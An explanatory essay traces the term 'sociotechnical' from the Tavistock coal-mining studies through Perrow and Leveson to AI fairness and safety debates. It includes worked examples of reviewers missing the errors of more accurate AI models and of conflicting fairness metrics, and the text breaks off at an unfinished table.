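# The term "sociotechnical" in AI safety and governance, and how it entered the mandates of national AI institutes

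## What it means to treat society and technology as one system

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and organizations that build it, run it and live with it, and the rules they follow. The social and technical parts affect each other. A railway, for example, includes its drivers, dispatchers and inspectors as well as its track and trains. Researchers developed the idea in the 1950s while studying how mechanization affected British coal mining. In AI safety and governance, people use the word "sociotechnical" mainly to say that nobody can judge how safe an AI system is by examining the software alone.

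*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on the evaluation of generative AI, describes "sociotechnical" as a trending word in AI communities whose original meaning is often diluted. This makes policy documents harder to interpret, because a strategy that uses the word can provide only for technical tests. An engineering team can also organize all its work around the idea without ever using the word.

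### Models, systems and the bodies that test them

A model is the trained program by itself, before anyone builds it into a product. An AI system is one or more models with the software, hardware and safeguards through which people use them. A chatbot, for example, is a language model plus an interface, standing instructions and filters. Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. A hospital and a bank can deploy the same model with different staff and rules, and its mistakes can have very different consequences in each place.

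An evaluation is an organized attempt to find out how a model or AI system behaves and what effects it has. A capability evaluation tests what the model or system can do, separately from its real use, for instance by giving it exam questions. A sociotechnical evaluation also covers how people use the system and how it affects institutions and society. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The UK and the US each set one up in November 2023. What an institute examines depends on its mandate, which is what official documents say it is for and may do, whether or not those documents include a statute.

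### Three claims under one word

People who call AI sociotechnical may be making any of three claims, and they often make all of them together.

The descriptive claim is that harm and benefit arise from the interaction of technology, people and institutions. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk evaluation, gives the example of a control room where an alert from an AI system directly triggers an operator's action. The outcome depends on the alert and on how the operator understands it, what the team's protocols require and what the regulations allow.

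The methodological claim, that technical tests alone cannot establish safety, follows almost directly from the descriptive claim. If the outcome depends on the operator as well as the alert, testing only the alert leaves part of the outcome unmeasured. A technical result could in principle be enough if it held whatever people did, as with a classifier that never erred and so needed no checking, but such results are rare. A test can still be indispensable even if it is insufficient. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call good scores on properties such as robustness and fairness "necessary for responsible design" but deny that they establish safety on their own.

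The normative claim is that the people a technology affects should have a say in its design. Dobbe (2022) ends *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* by writing that vulnerable people and communities "should have a seat at the table". The chapter applies the lessons of system safety to AI. System safety is an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, maintained by controls at every level from component to regulator.

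A person can fully accept the descriptive claim, which concerns how outcomes come about, without accepting the normative one, and care only about the owner's outcomes. For example, large technology companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, which Kroll and colleagues present as a sociotechnical practice. Engineers rehearse disasters, write up failures without assigning blame, and agree with management beforehand on how much failure is tolerable before a new feature has to wait. This practice gives organizations and incentives as much weight as code. But the company bases the tolerated amount of failure on its business goals, and it can do all of this without consulting users.

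Dobbe treats participation as a further demand. He warns that system safety methods "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because somebody has to decide what the formal model of the system contains. His warning implies that understanding a system as sociotechnical does not automatically include the affected people in those decisions.

The view that society and technology form one system supports a demand for participation by affected people only with a further premise. One of two possible premises is that affected people notice hazards that designers miss. Participation is then a means to safety, and whether it works is an empirical question. The evidence that Kroll and colleagues assemble is mixed. In Wikipedia's ORES project, which built machine-learning tools for judging edits, community members audited trial models, tuned parameters and relabeled training data, and they resolved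 many errors and biases. Kallina and colleagues (2025) found that participation in the US AI industry mostly starts late, serves to extract commercially useful concerns and rarely includes affected people who are not users.

The other premise is that justice requires people subject to a power to share in controlling it. This premise does not depend on sociotechnical theory. For example, villagers living below a dam could demand a say in its design even if only the concrete could fail.

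The claims appear together partly for historical reasons. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) draws on the older sociotechnical tradition in organizational design, and credits it with contributing participative design and the quality of working life as foundational concepts, alongside the tradition's core premise about systems. Later writers can move from one claim to the other without noticing. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes AI as a node in institutional and societal networks and, two sentences later, gives the goal as aligning sociotechnical systems with collective welfare. That may well be the right goal, but it does not follow from the fact that AI is part of such networks.

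### Where the system ends

Anyone who accepts the descriptive claim has to decide how much of the world the system includes. Dobbe defines sociotechnical AI systems as "technical AI artefacts, human agents, and institutions", where the artifact influences its environment by automating, supporting or augmenting decisions. He uses a rule from system safety to draw the boundary in a particular case. The system should include the conditions related to accidents over which its designers have some control. The arrangement of organizations and regulators that the field calls the safety control structure assigns responsibility for conditions beyond the designers' control.

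Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs satisfy a fairness metric, but officers using it may still make more arrests in neighborhoods that the police already patrol heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next model. An analyst who examines only the model cannot see this loop. Dobbe therefore expands the analysis to include where the data come from and the setting in which the police use the tool.

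Kroll and colleagues define "AI system" more broadly, as "a deployed, end-to-end socio-technical system". To the models, software and safeguards that the term usually covers, they add data pipelines, user interfaces, procurement, approval processes, incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". An analyst applying this definition to the policing tool would also examine the vendor, including who chose the metric, what the contract rewarded, and whether anyone inside the company had the authority to stop a release. Dobbe's term "institutions" can cover these questions, and he asks analysts to consider organizational dependencies and safety culture. But Kroll and colleagues include the developer's own organization in the definition itself, so an analyst cannot leave it out by oversight.

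The broad definition misses less, but it gives no rule for where the system ends, and Kroll and colleagues concede that the boundary is "often fungible and resistant to firm definition". Dobbe's rule does set a boundary, but its position depends on who applies the rule. A vendor with little influence over police practice could draw the boundary narrowly and leave the rest to supervisory institutions that may not exist.

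Kroll and colleagues define an AI system as "deployed", so a model awaiting release is not yet an AI system in their sense, although its training and review will later be parts of one. Dobbe allows for influence on a "real or virtual environment", which could include a simulated one. For a government institute that tests models before release, this difference determines whether the model being tested already counts as a sociotechnical system or only as a component of a future one.

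### When a better model makes a worse system

The interaction in the descriptive claim is often called coupling, which means that a change in one part alters how another part behaves. To see why coupling matters, suppose an office handles 10,000 benefit claims. A model proposes a decision on each, and human reviewers check the proposals. The number of errors that get through is 10,000 times the model's error rate times the share of errors the reviewers miss.

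Suppose an office uses model A to decide 10,000 cases, and the model gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. The reviewers know that it is fallible and catch 80% of the errors, so 100 get through. The office then switches to model B, which gets only 2% wrong, or 200 cases. After some months of seeing it get things right, the reviewers trust it and catch only 30% of its errors, so 140 get through. A capability evaluation would correctly rank model B higher, but the office now issues more wrong decisions than it did with model A.

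The following figures show how much worse the reviewers have to perform before the improvement disappears, with model B's error rate fixed at 2%.

| Share of model B's errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40 |
| 60% | 80 |
| 50% | 100 (equal to model A) |
| 30% | 140 |
| 0% | 200 |

If reviewers catch 50% of model B's errors, as many get through as with model A. Model A makes two and a half times as many errors, so the share that escapes review can rise from 20% to 50% before the benefit of switching to model B is gone. The switch can do harm only if reviewers were catching more than 60% of model A's errors. At 60%, 200 errors would have got through, which is as many as model B makes in total, so switching could not have done harm even if reviewers had stopped checking.

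Model B is still worth installing, because the best result in the table comes from combining it with a catch rate of 80%. The office might maintain that rate by changing how it samples, rotates or trains its reviewers. Joint optimization means designing the technical and social parts together in this way, because improving one alone can make the whole worse. The arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious and ignores correct proposals that suspicious reviewers overturn. The second omission matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that relying on a machine too little degrades a team's performance, just as relying on it too much does.

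### Whether reviewers really behave like this

The nearest real counterpart is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. The recruiters knew which kind they had. Those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and judged more accurately than those with the 85% AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence, but less clear on the yes-or-no decision alone. Either imperfect AI was better than none, and the perfect one was best.

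Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a simple mathematical model of effort. A reviewer examines a case properly only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile. A more precise machine leaves doubt less often, so the reviewer examines fewer cases and misses errors when the signal is confident but wrong. In the model, human and machine together are perfectly accurate only when the machine is useless, because the person then checks everything, or when the machine is perfect. The model assumes that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which overstates human accuracy, but Dell'Acqua expects the basic tension to remain in a more realistic version.

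The idea is older than current AI. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes earlier research on "complacency", people's tendency to miss more automation failures as the automation becomes more reliable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured the catch rate for people working with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own. The study gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correctly completed task came in between. The samples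 are small, and a cruder comparison of all tasks before and after a visible failure showed no difference. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's catch rate is not fixed and can change with the agent's most recent performance.

By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who checked legal requirements with an AI assistant generally did better than either the people or the assistant alone. They accepted some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect. Combinations tended to beat both when the humans alone were better than the AI alone.

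How an organization divides the work also seems to matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions where the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people worked on separate pieces of the question without seeing the model's answers. The reversal in the invented office is therefore possible but not certain, and it has to be measured in each deployment because a test of the model alone cannot reveal it.

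### What the word does not mean

Technology still matters when AI is treated as sociotechnical. With the catch rate held at 80%, replacing model A with model B cuts the errors that get through from 100 to 40, and that reduction matters however much attention is paid to office culture. Kroll and colleagues say they do not dismiss technical work on performance and reliability, but want to know when it makes real use safer. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists models, data, applications and policies as places to intervene in a sociotechnical system.

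The term "sociotechnical" can apply to future harms as well as present ones. Some people who use it think that only present harms count, or come close to that view. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from systems in use, but their definition of the term does not require them to. An AI system far more capable than today's would also have owners, operators and regulators, and its errors would be harder for them to catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* makes this connection by relating its findings to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

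## From coal mines to accident research, 1951 to 2018

By 1949 the British government had nationalized the coal mines and was mechanizing them, but productivity was not keeping pace. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, studied these problems with Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the institute was training in industrial research. Histories of sociotechnical thinking usually start with their 1951 paper, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting".

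### How the longwall changed the work

Before mechanization, small groups of men dug coal by hand from short stretches of the seam. Each group did the whole job, from cutting the coal to propping the roof, and largely supervised itself. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy".

The longwall method replaced these short stretches with one continuous face, often 80 to 100 yards long, worked by a team of 40 to 50 men over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal by machine and brought it down with explosives. The next shift shoveled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man had a single task, and nobody saw the whole cycle.

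The three shifts depended on each other. If the cutters did poor work, the fillers, who loaded the coal, had to dig out what the cutters had left. If the fillers did not finish, the conveyor could not move and the cycle stopped. By the time one shift discovered a problem, the men who had caused it had gone home. Trist and Bamforth found that groups blamed each other and that men looked after themselves or stayed away from work. *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast episode on the paper, adds that mechanization brought extra layers of management because managers could no longer observe the whole operation.

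Trist and Bamforth attributed the trouble to a poor fit between the mining method and the way managers had organized the men, not to bad machines or lazy miners. The method needed close cooperation across three shifts, but managers had divided the men into groups that had little reason or opportunity to cooperate.

Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found an unusual arrangement in the Haighmoor seam. The area's general manager had devised a new layout, and the miners had proposed staffing it with groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. Absence was low and output high. But the regional coal board feared losing managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. The field's founding text therefore concentrates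 on the breakdown, although the Haighmoor's success had given Trist and Bamforth the idea.

### Two ways of working the same kind of face

A fuller test came later in the 1950s in the Durham coalfield, where some teams had developed what miners called composite working. Men on these teams had several skills, rotated between tasks and shifts, and shared one pay packet equally. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one such team with a conventional team at a neighboring pit. Both worked the same seam with the same cutting technology.

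| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups paid separately | 14 | 1 |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |

The conventional team spent 32% of its time at the face on work outside its main tasks, most of it created by one group for another. Management paid the cutters by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and the next shift had to clear it. Nobody objected, because management paid extra for the additional work. On the composite face, anyone who left a mess might have to clear it up himself and lose pay because of the delay, so that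 team spent almost no time on such work.

Trist later put the composite team's output advantage at 25%, on faces "similar in every respect" except the organization of work. In the original figures, the raw difference is 51%, but the composite face had thicker coal and better haulage. After allowing for both, Trist and colleagues put the composite team at 95% of its potential and the conventional team at 78%, an advantage of about 22%. The allowance for haulage may be too generous to the conventional team, since managers kept pulling maintenance men away to rescue late cycles. Without that allowance, the conventional team reached only 67%.

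The bigger difficulty is that the two teams differed in several ways. The composite men had chosen their own teammates, had more skills, and worked under a different pay scheme, in which 42% of possible earnings depended on the team's output. The comparison cannot show how much of the result came from rotation rather than pay.

A second comparison removes some of this doubt. Trist and colleagues compared the composite team with another in the same pit that used the same machines and haulage, worked under the same pay agreement and had also chosen its own members. But on this second team each man mostly kept to one job in one place. The composite team, whose members rotated, consistently got 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, only 20 or 30 tons a week. The difference in absence was more striking. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled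 on the fixed-job team and did not measurably change on the rotating one. The fixed-job men tried to clear any backlog within the shift that took it over, while the rotating team spread the extra work over two or three shifts.

Engineers at the time commonly believed that a given technology permits only one way of organizing the work, and one counterexample is enough to refute that. Because the evidence comes from three teams in one coalfield, it cannot show how large the benefit of composite working usually is. Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones.

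### Joint optimization

The mining researchers had looked for the best match between machines and work groups. In the 1960s, Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist who worked with Trist at the Tavistock, generalized this idea as joint optimization, in connection with a Norwegian program on industrial democracy. Although machines obey physical laws and people have purposes of their own, coal mining depends on both working together.

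Suppose that performance P depends on a technical design t and a social design s. If P were the sum of a technical part and a social part, f(t) + g(s), engineers and managers could optimize their parts separately and lose nothing. Joint optimization, or designing the two together, matters only if the best t depends on s, or the best s on t. The Durham comparisons kept the technology roughly constant and varied the organization, so they show that s matters but not that the best s changes with t. The evidence that it does comes from the older contrast between hand mining and the longwall. Small, close-knit groups had served hand mining well, but on the longwall such groups, each with its own task and pay, got in one another's way. This is suggestive, but it was not a controlled test.

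Albert Cherns, a Tavistock associate, published nine principles of sociotechnical design in 1976, which Mumford summarizes in *Socio-Technical Design*. One, "minimal critical specification", is that designers should specify only what is essential. In practice, this often means giving a team clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. Another is that information should go first to the people who need it to act. Cherns would send figures on a team's efficiency to the team first, whereas a bureaucratic firm sends them to the team's managers.

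### Who decides what counts as optimal

Joint optimization is hard to specify. Trist names two outcomes, economic performance and job satisfaction, but does not say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. This does not matter if a design raises both, as composite working seems to have done, but if it raises output and makes the work duller, readers cannot judge from the theory alone whether it is an improvement. Mumford, who spent much of her career applying sociotechnical ideas to computer systems, acknowledges that people have interpreted the objective in many ways.

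Employers often settled the question in practice, which led to the complaint that the approach served managers. Mumford reports that French unions in the 1970s suspected job redesign was another way to exploit workers, and that many Norwegian workers assumed any change that came from management would be for the worse. Managers also had reasons for caution. When Trist asked a union leader in Ahmedabad, India, why group working had not spread from one successful textile company to others, the union leader said the other owners did not want to share power.

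Participatory design was a reply to this complaint. At the Norwegian Computing Center, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's group taught trade unionists about new technology so that they could bargain over it. Researchers in this Scandinavian tradition, such as Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, argued in the 1980s that sociotechnical designers had assumed a harmony between owners and workers that did not exist, and that workers therefore needed their own experts and demands before they sat down with management. This answers the charge of serving managers better than the charge of vagueness, because it provides no formula for weighing output against the quality of work and leaves the trade-off to negotiation between parties of more equal strength.

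Few of the industrial projects lasted. Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 of them by 1973, but Mumford concludes that most companies came to see bureaucracy as the safer choice. The National Coal Board received the Durham results in 1958 and did not dispute them, but it was busy closing pits and did not act on them. Miners' older habits of group working may have lasted longer than this suggests. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that British miners kept much of their group autonomy through changes in pay and machinery, and lost it only when full automation brought surveillance.

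Safety was a side benefit in most of this work. At one American coal mine, however, the union cooperated with a trial of autonomous groups in the 1970s because it hoped for fewer accidents. Trist reports good results for safety and productivity, though resentment among miners outside the experiment later split the union. By then, a separate group of researchers was studying why sociotechnical systems fail.

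### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. The backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had shut, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators, misled about the reactor's state, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but nobody had planned for them to happen together.

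In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow explains such events by two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling. Perrow reserves this term for processes with no slack, where steps cannot wait and there is little chance to improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a misunderstanding between two departments can go unresolved for a week without harm. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that some serious accidents are inevitable in such a system. He calls them "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

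Perrow's argument also sets a limit on the Tavistock remedy. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to carry out a prescribed response at once, which calls for central control. Perrow thinks no organization can do both fully. The rotating team in Durham could take three shifts to clear a backlog, but the operators of an overheating reactor do not have that time. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

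Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this after studying organizations that seemed to manage both. On US aircraft carriers they found a strict hierarchy in which the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if he saw a danger. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views against the record of US nuclear weapons and reported a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's account better. But Perrow's theory has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so it is often unclear whether an organization is an exception to the theory or falls outside it.

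### Leveson's theory of safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects Perrow's pessimism but keeps his interest in interactions. She set out her theory in a 2004 paper, "A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems", and in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The theory belongs to system safety, the tradition Dobbe draws on. Its link with the Tavistock is mostly indirect. Both drew on mid-twentieth-century general systems theory, and Trist says the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's 1950 paper on open systems influenced his work.

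Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and cannot be found by examining its parts one at a time. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but whether it is safe for the valve to open depends on what the rest of the plant is doing at that moment. A perfectly reliable component can therefore still act unsafely.

In her account, enforcing constraints keeps a system safe. One such constraint is "the engines must not shut down while the craft is above the ground". A constraint rules out certain states and leaves everything else open, much like Cherns's minimal specification. Constraints are enforced through a hierarchy in which legislators and regulators constrain companies, managers constrain projects, and operators or software constrain the physical process. Feedback must travel back up the hierarchy as sensor readings, test results and incident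 reports. Every controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when that model is wrong or when nobody enforces an important constraint.

Leveson builds here on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes organizations toward the edge of safe operation. Because each step looks reasonable to the person who takes it, a system that starts out safe can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so.

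One of her main examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only the most probable cause. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs sprang open about 1,500 meters up, the jolt could produce a brief false signal, which the software stored. At 40 meters the software began using the touchdown readings, read the stored signal and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second, roughly nine times the planned speed.

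On this account, no component broke. Sensors of this kind often give brief false signals when machinery moves. The engines stopped on command, and the software met its written requirements. Those requirements did not mention the false signals, although the project's own tests of the legs had recorded them. A higher-level requirement barred any use of the touchdown data until shortly before landing, but it did not mention the false signals either, so the programmers had no warning that they needed to discard earlier readings. In Cherns's terms, the information had not reached the people who needed it to act.

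An investigator using Leveson's theory would next look higher in the hierarchy. A full test of the landing sequence could have exposed the problem, but the engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for that test. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test with the legs opening. A separate review of NASA's Mars program judged that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. More reliable sensors of the same type would not have fixed any of these problems.

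Perrow could fairly describe the loss as an unforeseen interaction in a tightly coupled system, but "inevitable" seems the wrong word, because somebody on the project had the data that would have revealed the interaction and a few lines of code would have prevented the loss. Leveson's approach is therefore more useful to an engineer. Its weakness is that no accident could count against the theory, since an analyst can always name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce. The test of the theory is whether it helps people find the missing constraints before an accident. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook sets out a procedure for doing this, which engineers have since applied to AI.

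## How machine-learning researchers took up the word, 2018 to 2022

Machine-learning researchers took up the word "sociotechnical" through a dispute about fairness. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will or will not repay. By the mid-2010s, researchers worried that classifiers trained on past decisions would repeat the discrimination in those decisions. They treated this as an engineering problem, picking a mathematical definition of fairness and then adjusting the data, the training or the outputs until the classifier satisfied it. The definition covered only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but the harm depended on the courts, employers and agencies that used the outputs.

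### Why two definitions of a fair score conflict

The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for both. An invented example shows how both could be right. Two groups have 1,000 people each. In both, the score labels 60% of future reoffenders high-risk, and two-thirds of the people labeled high-risk reoffend.

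| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled | 30% | 7.5% |

A high-risk label can be equally reliable in two groups even though a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders labeled high-risk, and v the share of high-risk labels that prove right. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled is then p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t. If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the wrongly labeled shares must also differ, unless the score labels nobody wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published proofs of such conflicts in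 2017, but the proofs do not show which kind of equality a court should give up.

### Fairness as a property of courts and employers

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that the problem went deeper than the choice of fairness formula. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction: they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. In the researchers' view, fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, so calling the classifier itself fair is a category error. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were partly criticizing their own work, because in 2015 they had helped turn a guideline from US employment law into a fairness formula.

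Machine-learning researchers took the word from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Scholars in that field use it, as *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) explains, to signal that nobody can understand technology and the social world separately. The Tavistock researchers had treated the social and the technical as two parts that designers should fit together. Selbst and colleagues cite none of the coal-mining studies, although their advice to consider people and machines together comes close to joint optimization.

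### The five traps

The framing trap is modeling only part of the system in which fairness has to hold. The main example is a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. A judge sees the score and decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows it for one group, but in the other detains 10 more of every 100, whom the tool would have released. The judge has then detained 30% of one group and 40% of the other, although the tool recommended the same rate for both.

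Selbst and colleagues propose "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for treating people, incentives and regulations as part of the system being designed. They concede that nobody can include everything, so they suggest including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which elements a fairness guarantee covers. This sets a minimum but does not tell a designer when to stop adding elements.

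Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool made for one social setting in another. Machine learning encourages this because predicting loan default, reoffending or poor job performance can be the same mathematical task. But the consequences of error differ. An employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly treats a defendant as dangerous may keep that person in jail. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness.

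The remedy for this trap draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. Akrich calls a designer's assumptions about use a "script". Under the remedy, machine-learning researchers would write down the intended uses and limits of their code, and expect to modify any ready-made algorithm, even one labeled fair.

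The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Fairness is partly about procedure. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but the same firing for another reason may be legal, and a formula based only on outcomes would treat the two the same. The employment guideline that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had formalized compares groups' selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning. In law, this comparison is only the first step, because the employer can then show that its selection test was necessary for the job, and the worker can respond that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. Fairness also depends on context, and people legitimately argue about it and change their minds.

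Selbst and colleagues allow for formulas but ask whose problem each one solves. They warn against "rhetorical closure", in which researchers declare a problem solved after redefining it as one they can solve. For a court, they suggest a model that people can interpret and a formal procedure that lets defense lawyers challenge a score before the judge.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and either habit may change with familiarity. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness addresses only one of at least seven recognized purposes of punishment, preventing further crimes by the offender. Judges may start to neglect others, such as rehabilitation, because no number represents them. Defendants can adapt too. COMPAS relied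 partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, which gave people a reason to lie. The remedy is to run pilot studies and work through "what if" scenarios, such as a newly elected government keeping people in jail with a tool meant to reduce detention.

Solutionism, the last trap, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A non-technical answer is most likely to be best when people still disagree about what counts as fair, or when the situation is too complex to model. A designer should compare a proposed risk score with the existing human process and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. Sometimes the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's did for risk assessment in sentencing, and a designer there would go on to consider the other four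 traps.

Selbst and colleagues recommend checking the traps in reverse order, starting with solutionism, because a designer who works outward from the tool never asks whether to build it. Their argument is conceptual, and some of their cases, including the dishonest defendants, are hypothetical. The argument shows that a fairness guarantee can fail in these ways, but not how often.

### What "safe" means and who decides

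Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the traps to AI safety in *AI Development for the Public Interest*. They argued that researchers in that field had rightly begun to question the objectives engineers give to machines, but still handled effects on society in a narrowly formal way. Researchers studying automated vehicles, for example, mostly model the vehicles' effect on roads and traffic, and do not ask whether such vehicles should dominate future transport.

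In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) developed a fuller argument about safety. Unlike the fairness researchers, they quote both Trist and Leveson, connecting the older traditions with the newer one. They start from the premise that every AI system needs "a consensus definition of what it would mean for it to be safe". Existing proposals locate safety in the technical design, the operating conditions or the users' experience, which leaves the word "safety" vague.

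"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares the vagueness of what counts as safe AI to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. On one view, an exact number exists and people do not know it. The paper links this view to alignment researchers who try to learn human preferences from behavior, as if the right answer were there to be discovered. But behavior can be hard to observe, and observing it closely can amount to surveillance. On a second view, no fact makes one boundary correct. The paper links this view to critics who reject technologies such as facial recognition outright, and questions whether refusal alone leads to anything better. On a third view, each community's usage fixes the meaning, much as fairness researchers settle on metrics, but this fails when communities disagree.

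Dobbe and colleagues base their own answer on the distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy. More data may resolve engineers' uncertainty about a standard, but an indeterminate standard does not exist yet, so people have to create it. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that they matter to a similar degree but differ in kind, and neither is better. Chang was writing about choices individuals make. When a choice affects many people with different interests and unequal power, it becomes political, and Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should deliberate with those people and give them ways to dissent.

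The last step needs a further premise, because someone could agree that no formula settles what "safe" means and still leave the decision to a regulator or the owner. Dobbe and colleagues supply a democratic premise, drawn partly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent keeps a majority from simply imposing its decisions.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) recount a dispute over facial recognition that illustrates the argument. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The software falsely matched 28 members, about 40% of them people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the level of certainty needed to report a match, lower than the company recommended for high-risk uses. Further tests could show how many errors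 occur at each threshold, but not whether "safe" means safe when customers follow the instructions or safe when used by police who might not follow them.

Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a sociotechnical gap from the computer scientist Mark Ackerman, who described it as the gap between the social needs a computer system ought to meet and those engineers can build for. Amazon's case is an example, because the company could supply an adjustable threshold and written advice, but the public needed assurance that police would choose a strict setting.

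They ask developers to address such gaps at four stages, and to return to earlier stages when new disagreements appear.

| Stage | The hard choice | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
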